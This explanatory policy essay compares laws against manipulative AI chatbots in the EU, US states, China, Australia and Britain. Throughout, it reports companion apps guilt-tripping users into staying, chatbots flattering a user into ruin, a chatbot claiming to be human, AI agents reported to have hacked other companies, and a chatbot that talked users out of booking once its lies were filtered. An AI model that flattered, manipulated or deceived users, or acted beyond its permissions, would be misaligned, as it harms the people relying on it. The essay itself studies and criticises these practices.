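National authorities do most of the enforcement. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* lists 72 bodies with a role in overseeing or enforcing the Act across 30 countries. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

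The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The manipulation ban still applies. The original proposal would also have made the Commission's AI Office responsible for chatbots that run on their provider's own model, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explained in March. This would have included ChatGPT.

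At least part of that transfer seems to have survived. The Omnibus also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. In its December announcement, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission says that national authorities and the AI Office will both enforce that ban, and it offers a complaint form for systems within the AI Office's remit.

The AI Office's first known investigation concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other companies, rather than manipulation (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Euronews reported the investigation in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Even Italy's action against the companion app Replika relied on data protection law.

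### A companion app that makes leaving hard

Suppose an adult says goodnight to a companion app on the European market and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Making someone feel guilty for leaving is plausibly a manipulative technique. If the company told the model to retain users, the company also had the objective of changing their behaviour. If the model instead learned the reply from romantic fiction, its effect on users' behaviour could be enough without that objective.

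It is doubtful that these messages distort behaviour as the ban requires. The user may stay for another half minute, but they know what they are choosing and can still close the app. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors, most participants who replied to such messages repeated that they were leaving. A regulator would struggle to show that one plea had appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide.

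The significant harm test is even harder. The European Commission gives two examples of companion apps. One uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicide. The ban is meant to prevent this kind of harm. The other imitates a human to keep people more engaged, but it is lawful because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

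An app that pleads with users not to leave every night could belong in either group. To place it in the first group, a regulator would need evidence that months of such pleading make people dependent. The farewell experiment lasted only minutes, which is too short to show this. The month-long trials by Kirk's team are more relevant, but the greater attachment they found isn't in itself significant harm.

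The case would be stronger if the user were 14, because point (b) would apply and the regulator wouldn't have to show that the app had impaired an informed decision. The Commission also recommends caution where the harm to children is uncertain, and one of its examples is a system that simulates emotion in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment in children.

### A chatbot that flatters someone into ruin

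Now suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to put his €80,000 savings into a café that sells only cereal. The chatbot calls the idea brilliant, he invests, and he loses everything. This time the significant harm is obvious, and the first doubt is whether the chatbot's praise counts as a technique the ban covers.

The European Commission's closest example to sycophancy is a wellness chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water. Whatever the company intended, the chatbot breaks the ban if the company could expect some users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm but took no appropriate precautions. A company that never tested for sycophancy would be in a similar position, even if nobody told its chatbot to flatter users. Since OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025, no large developer can plausibly call the problem unforeseeable.

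A company that tested its model for flattery and trained against it has a much better defence, because it could argue that the remaining flattery is incidental and that it took appropriate precautions. Calling a bad plan "brilliant" is also hard to classify as deception, because it is an opinion rather than a false statement of fact.

It is also hard to show that the man would have decided differently. He was probably leaning towards the café before he asked, and the chatbot only agreed with him. Cheng's experiments on flattery would help the regulator, while Conlon and Schwardmann's would help the company. If the man had found three serious flaws in his plan and the chatbot had persuaded him to dismiss each one, the transcript would be better evidence than either study.

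### Whether small harms add up

The harm threshold is especially important when automation spreads small harms across many users. In the earlier example, manipulative goodbyes gained a companion app about 3,300 hours of use a day, but each one kept the user for only about 27 seconds. The harm is large if those hours are counted together, but it may not meet the threshold if each user's loss has to be significant by itself.

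The European Commission seems to take the second view. It lists the number of people affected as one of the factors that make harm significant, but says that the effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case". The most natural reading is that affecting many people can make a serious harm worse, and perhaps make a borderline harm significant, but that losing half a minute is not a significant harm, however many people it happens to.

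Repeated harm to the same person is different, because the Commission says that psychological harm can accumulate and that brief, reversible effects may matter if they happen often. Someone who loses half an hour of sleep every night for a year loses more than 180 hours. A regulator could treat that as one harm if it could show that an app caused the loss.

A court might be more willing than the Commission to add up harms across people. Point (a) refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", which could describe a million people who each lose a little. But the Commission also says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. Until a court rules, a company that manipulates many people slightly faces much less risk under Article 5 than one that seriously harms a few.

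### What other European rules could catch

Several other laws cover manipulation without requiring significant harm, though each has gaps of its own.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 | A chatbot can disclose this and still manipulate |
| Duties for powerful general-purpose models | The Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 | Instructions that an app company adds to someone else's model |
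| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force; dates from 2005 | Influence unrelated to a commercial decision |
| Digital Services Act | In force | Many stand-alone chatbots |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Not yet law |

The AI Act's disclosure rule requires chatbots to tell users that they aren't human, as Verdict reported when enforcement began. This would address cases like "Big sis Billie", the Meta character that told a confused man it was real. The rule would do little about flattery, as Cheng's experiment with AI labels showed. The Commission says that a chatbot that discloses it is an AI can still break Article 5.

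The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Commission includes "harmful manipulation" among these, according to McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet this duty. It focuses mainly on models that could distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do, so it calls for the kind of pre-release testing that Google does.

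Since August the Commission has been able to examine such models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But these duties apply to the model's developer, and may not cover a company offering AI companions that takes a well-tested model and instructs it to discourage users from leaving.

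Consumer law looks like the best route against manipulative goodbyes. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise make, and it does not require significant harm. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service already counts as such a decision under the prevailing interpretation. An app that pressures a user to stay could therefore break consumer law even if the user stays only briefly.

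The cereal café is a harder case for consumer law because the man's disastrous decision wasn't about anything the chatbot company was selling him. Unless the flattery was also meant to keep him subscribed, the directive probably doesn't help him.

The Digital Services Act prohibits dark patterns on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. The prohibition excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and a chatbot that talks privately with one person doesn't fit easily into the Act's definition of a platform. The Act may be more useful against the services that distribute chatbots. On the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission used the Act to ask Apple's and Google's app stores what they were doing about nudification apps, and it could ask similar questions about dangerous companion apps.

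### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the 2005 directive and close some of these gaps. The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the proposal in November. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on it. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it can't protect anyone before late 2027.

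The proposal would prohibit businesses from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The proposal would also confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Courts would still have to decide whether a sentence that a model generates on the spot is part of an "interface", though that seems likely when the product is the generated text itself.

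Vulnerability would depend less on belonging to a fixed group. Any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgment could make them vulnerable. That might include a recent bereavement or severe loneliness, which point (b) of the AI Act's ban leaves out.

The proposal also contains a blacklist of designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. A leaked draft listed ten, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Commission could add to the list without a new law, so it could ban guilt-tripping goodbyes by name.

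Critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) say the proposal doesn't go far enough. Sibony and colleagues welcome much of the proposal but say it still needs careful study, partly to find out whether it would protect people who deal with AI agents.

### Too narrow or too vague

The main argument that Article 5 is too narrow concerns its harm threshold. Automation makes it easy to manipulate millions of people slightly, and the ban is weakest against this kind of manipulation. The ban also permits some manipulation. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefits outweigh the discomfort. Anyone who thinks that bypassing a person's judgment is wrong in itself will object to this.

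The main defence of Article 5's threshold is that the article was meant to work alongside other laws. A fine of 7% of turnover would be out of proportion to a chatbot's clingy goodbye, and consumer law can deal with lesser manipulation. Without a threshold, the ban might also cover ordinary advertising. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on consumer authorities actually pursuing chatbot companies.

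The exception for companies that take precautions is easier to defend. A chatbot that has a billion conversations a month will sometimes manipulate people, however carefully its developer trained it. If every manipulative reply broke the law, no one could legally offer a chatbot, and developers would gain nothing by making such replies rarer.

One complaint about the ban is that companies can't tell what it covers. The AI Act doesn't define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, vulnerability or significant harm. The Commission's guidelines help, but they repeatedly call for a case-by-case assessment. Their two examples of companion apps differ mainly in whether the apps are likely to cause serious harm, which is what a developer would want the guidelines to help predict.

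Defenders can reply that European consumer law has used similarly open terms since 2005, and courts and regulators have gradually clarified what they mean. A precise definition would also be easy to evade. If the law prohibited only a list of phrases, a company could train its model to make people feel guilty with different words.

That reply would be more convincing if anyone had enforced the ban. Open terms become clearer through decisions, and after 22 months there have been none on manipulation under Article 5. A cautious company may therefore avoid harmless features while a reckless one carries on. The Digital Fairness Act looks better designed because it combines a general rule with a blacklist that the Commission can update. This gives companies some clear prohibitions without letting them treat everything else as permitted.

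## Laws and enforcement on companion chatbots

Several American states and China have passed laws specifically on companion chatbots. The earliest, in New York and California, mainly require notices, such as a reminder that the chatbot isn't human. Newer laws also limit what chatbots may do, such as flattering a child or continuing to talk when a user wants to leave.

The evidence that notices help is weak. The evidence for some of the design rules is better, but the American ones protect only minors, and the strictest of them had not taken effect by early December 2026. China's rules also protect adults, but the largest Chinese chatbot companies responded to them by abruptly removing features that many people had grown attached to.

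### What California's SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by maintaining a relationship over many conversations. Replika clearly qualifies. ChatGPT probably does too, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do.

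The law exempts chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. The meal-planning company's chatbot would be exempt while it dealt only with subscriptions, but it might lose the exemption if it also consoled customers about their divorces.

Companies have three duties towards all users. They must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. And they must have a published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

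If a company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to tell them that they are talking to an AI and to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging them to have sex. During continuing use, the company must remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. But the law doesn't require companies to check ages, so a company that avoids finding out who is a minor has fewer duties.

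From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in danger, that the software had improved, or that it was raising more false alarms. The law doesn't require companies to report how many crises the software missed, which would be more useful.

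Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum makes it worthwhile to sue over small harms. However, a user has to show that the violation caused an injury, which would be difficult if the company's only fault was leaving out a notice.

SB 243 doesn't stop a companion app from pleading with an adult not to leave. Even its disclosure requirement might not have saved the man who set out to meet Meta's "Big sis Billie", because that chat opened with a notice that soon scrolled off the screen. His family could have argued, though, that the notice didn't meet the law's requirement to be "clear and conspicuous".

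### New York's first law

New York's law took effect two months earlier, on 5 November 2025, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Its suicide protocol resembles California's, but its notices go to adults as well as minors. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a company must tell every user that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours after that.

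The law covers fewer products than SB 243. A chatbot counts as a companion only if it remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, so a company could avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions. The law also exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI might argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT.

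### The stricter laws for children

Both states passed much stricter laws for under-18s in autumn 2026.

| | California, 2025 (SB 243) | New York, 2025 | California, 2026 (Adam's Law) | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main approach | Notices and a suicide protocol | Notices and a suicide protocol | Default limits, risk assessments and restricted behaviours | Twelve banned features |
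| Who can sue | Anyone injured | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Attorney general |
| Money at stake | At least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child, or the child's damages | Up to $25,000 per violation |

California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in ZwillGen's *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), suggests that companies that pay for safety controls may support such laws so that their competitors have to pay for them too.

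The text of *SB 1119*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), sets defaults that only a parent can change. A child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, gets no push notifications, and uses a chatbot that doesn't carry over information from earlier conversations. Unlike OpenAI's parental controls, these defaults apply even if no parent links an account.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things to a child. These include:

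- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- asking for money to keep the relationship going
- praising the child out of proportion to the context
- discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern

Several of these match tactics that De Freitas and his co-authors found in companion apps. An app that told a 15-year-old user "I exist solely for you, remember?" would break at least one of these rules, but it would break none by saying the same to an 18-year-old.

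If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets it choose between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. This is weaker than Lecher's description, which says companies will have to alert parents. Companies must also commission independent safety audits, starting by 2029, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, which may have the strongest incentive to keep children talking.

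In the first half of 2027, companion chatbot companies in California may also have no legal duty to remind children to take breaks. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and gives no later date for the deletion, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January, when most new California laws do. The replacement duties start on 1 July. This looks like a drafting mistake, and companies could keep the reminders running anyway.

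New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bans twelve "unsafe" chatbot features for minors and applies to nearly any chatbot that holds a conversation. The governor signed it on 28 October, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The banned features include clearly harmful ones, such as encouraging secrecy or promoting suicide, but also parts of ordinary conversation, such as flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion that the chatbot is a human character.

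Read literally, the ban would prevent a history app from letting a 15-year-old interview Abraham Lincoln. A chatbot also couldn't use anything personal that a minor had said more than 12 hours before or in an earlier session, so a teenager would have to mention a nut allergy every time they asked for a recipe. The memory rule has no exception for safety, so a chatbot might have to ignore that a child had talked about suicide the day before. California's law, by contrast, lets companies keep information they need to protect the child.

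Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue rules to clarify this, but companies had only two months between the law's signing and its start date.

Oregon and Washington have narrower laws that also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, they restrict the use of specific manipulative tactics on minors, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. Naming the tactics helps companies know what to remove, though a model could learn one that nobody has named.

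### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a comparable law by mid-November 2026. A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August, but senators still had to settle their differences with the House, which had passed its own bill (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four proposals in all, covering addictive design and chatbots. Several senators called the House's package "toothless".

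Two other bipartisan bills deal directly with chatbots and children. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, partly out of concern about emotional dependence (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). In November, some senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

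A federal law could also weaken protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. If Congress passed such a bill, California and New York might lose their new rules before anyone found out whether they worked.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China issued its *Interim Measures* on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's personality and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not tools for customer service, work or study. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the rules article by article.

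Providers must not cater to users so excessively that users become dependent or their real relationships suffer. They also must not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. These bans protect adults as well as children, and unlike the EU's AI Act, the ban on fostering dependence doesn't require "significant harm".

The rules also cover manipulative goodbyes. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. A regulator could apply this to a message such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" without deciding whether it was manipulative.

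China's rules on AI companion bots ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Users must also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) and Just Security describe this reminder as a general requirement, while Latham & Watkins link it to signs of dependence.

Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a large company. The government's main leverage is its power to suspend a service and make app stores remove it. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This allows regulators to step in before anyone is harmed, although the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence.

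The largest companies complied by shutting down the characters that users had built. Tencent's Yuanbao did this before Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. Just Security reports that users had only ten days' notice, and that some mourned characters modelled on dead relatives or partners. Smaller apps kept running, so some of those users may have moved to companies that regulators watch less closely.

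Other countries should be careful about copying these rules. The article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that violates "socialist core values", and a regulator could easily use that control over what a companion can talk about for political censorship. But the rule on letting people leave doesn't depend on the rest, and a democracy could adopt it without regulating opinions.

### Australia and Britain

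Australia's rules mainly restrict what children can see. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companion chatbot companies must keep minors away from sexual content and material that promotes self-harm, using age checks where necessary. The eSafety Commissioner can also order companies to explain how they protect children, and sent such orders to four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, in October 2025. The codes could stop a chatbot from having a sexual conversation with a 13-year-old, but not from guilt-tripping the child, because a guilt trip contains no prohibited material.

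Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and content that harms children. This is closer to a duty of care, because companies have to look for problems themselves. But Parliament wrote the 2023 act mainly for social media and search engines, and a private conversation with a company's own chatbot could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That change wouldn't cover a chatbot that begs an adult not to end a conversation, because such messages aren't illegal content.

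### Enforcement under older laws

The best-known penalty against a companion chatbot company so far is for misusing data. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million because the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data, explained its practices poorly and did not check ages properly.

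Data protection law let the authority act years before any law on companion chatbots existed. It can also apply to the product's design, because a companion chatbot needs personal data to remember its users. However, Luka could correct all of those faults and still offer a chatbot that pressures people to stay.

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, including Tech Justice Law, complained about Replika to the US Federal Trade Commission. They alleged that its maker, Luka, advertised deceptively to vulnerable people and designed the chatbot to make users emotionally dependent. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it wouldn't need a new law to take up the complaint. It doesn't appear to have brought a case.

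The FTC opened a broader inquiry in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. These orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Just Security reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action. The inquiry could still be valuable if the FTC published what it learned, since outsiders know little about how companies measure and reward engagement.

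### Which duties have evidence behind them

A notice does not change the chatbot and relies on the user to respond, whereas a design rule governs what the company can build or how it must train its model.

| Duty | Type | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is an AI | Notice | Useful against impersonation, but weak against flattery |
| Remind users to take a break | Notice | Probably a small effect |
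| Refer users in crisis to a helpline | Mostly notice | Sensible, but tests show missed cases |
| Limit children's time | Design | Plausible but untested |
| Let users leave | Design | Good evidence that pressure prolongs chats |
| Restrict flattery | Design | Good evidence that it affects judgment |
| Restrict simulated affection | Design | Good evidence that it increases attachment |

Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI helps people who have been deceived into thinking it is human. But most users of companion apps already know they are talking to an AI, and Cheng's team found that labelling advice as AI-generated did not weaken the effect of flattery.

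Repeated reminders might even do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use companion chatbots, argued in 2026 that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so reminding them of this may not reduce their attachment. For an isolated person, the reminder may be painful because it shows that no real person is listening. This is an argument rather than a trial result, and it has to be weighed against the danger to confused or delusional users who no longer understand what the chatbot is. A company could reduce both risks by clearly disclosing at the start that the chatbot isn't human and repeating this when a user seems unsure, instead of every three hours.

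Break reminders are better studied in gambling than in chatbots. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-up messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. Only 0.67% of players stopped after a simple message, and 1.39% after a fuller one that also told them how few people play that long. Chatbot users may be easier to interrupt than gamblers, but a reminder every three hours will not reach most of them. Someone who chats for half an hour eight times a day might never see one.

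California's one-hour limit would be much harder to ignore, and it might end conversations before a chatbot's safeguards start to weaken. But the daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child could spend two hours with each of three companies' chatbots and stay within every limit.

All rules for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its age check is right 95% of the time for both groups. The check would miss 5,000 minors and wrongly put 45,000 adults in the children's version, where they would be almost a third of the users. Determined children can also get around stronger checks. China can tie accounts to national identity numbers, but Just Security reports that minors there register with an adult's number or phone.

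Age checks can reduce the number of children using companion chatbots meant for adults, but a company shouldn't rely on them to make an unsafe adult version acceptable. If a chatbot didn't pressure anyone to stay, it would matter much less when an age check mistook a 15-year-old for an adult.

### The case for a duty of care

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, whichever feature caused it. Its main advantage over a list of banned tactics is that it would still apply when models find new ones. When Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking chatbot's lies, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. A company following a list could stop once it had removed the lies, but a duty of care would require it to look for whatever replaced them.

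A general duty of care could also protect adults, whom most of the new American rules leave out. Adam's Law already imposes something close to this duty for children by requiring companies to assess the risks of a new chatbot and take reasonable steps to reduce any they find. But companies that assess their own products have a reason not to look hard for risks, and outside audits will at first cover only the largest companies.

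Critics object that "harm" is too vague. To narrow the term, Adam's Law covers psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child". This protects companies from liability whenever a teenager is merely disappointed, but it may leave out unusually vulnerable children, who need protection most. It is also unclear whether a gradual increase in loneliness would count as severe. As with the EU's ban, court decisions could clarify the duty over time, and a short list of banned practices would help in the meantime.

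Age verification also burdens adults. This objection is strongest in New York, because a company must check that a user isn't a minor before offering any of the twelve features. These include opinions and memory of earlier personal conversations, so most adults who want an ordinary chatbot would have to prove their age. To reduce the burden, the law requires companies to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. They must also delete the data afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it.

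California's approach is less intrusive. Companies can rely on an age signal from the user's device or app store, or skip the age check and give everyone most of the children's protections. In the system California originally passed, the signal depends on the age entered when someone sets up the device, so it is better at protecting privacy than at identifying children who lie about their age.

The remaining objection is that these laws restrict speech. Parsons expects groups to challenge more restrictive AI laws if they come close to infringing First Amendment rights. New York's law looks vulnerable because it bans whole categories of expression, such as opinions, even when a teenager asks for them. Teenagers also have an interest in receiving information, which California recognises by explicitly allowing chatbots to give them age-appropriate help with abuse, bullying and neglect.

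Supporters can reply that a company has no obvious right to tell a child that its software loves them, and that the judge in the Garcia case was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But other judges may disagree. Rules on session length, notifications and letting users leave are probably easier to defend in court, because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says. Under New York's law, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so the ban on encouraging secrecy could stand even if the ban on opinions is struck down.
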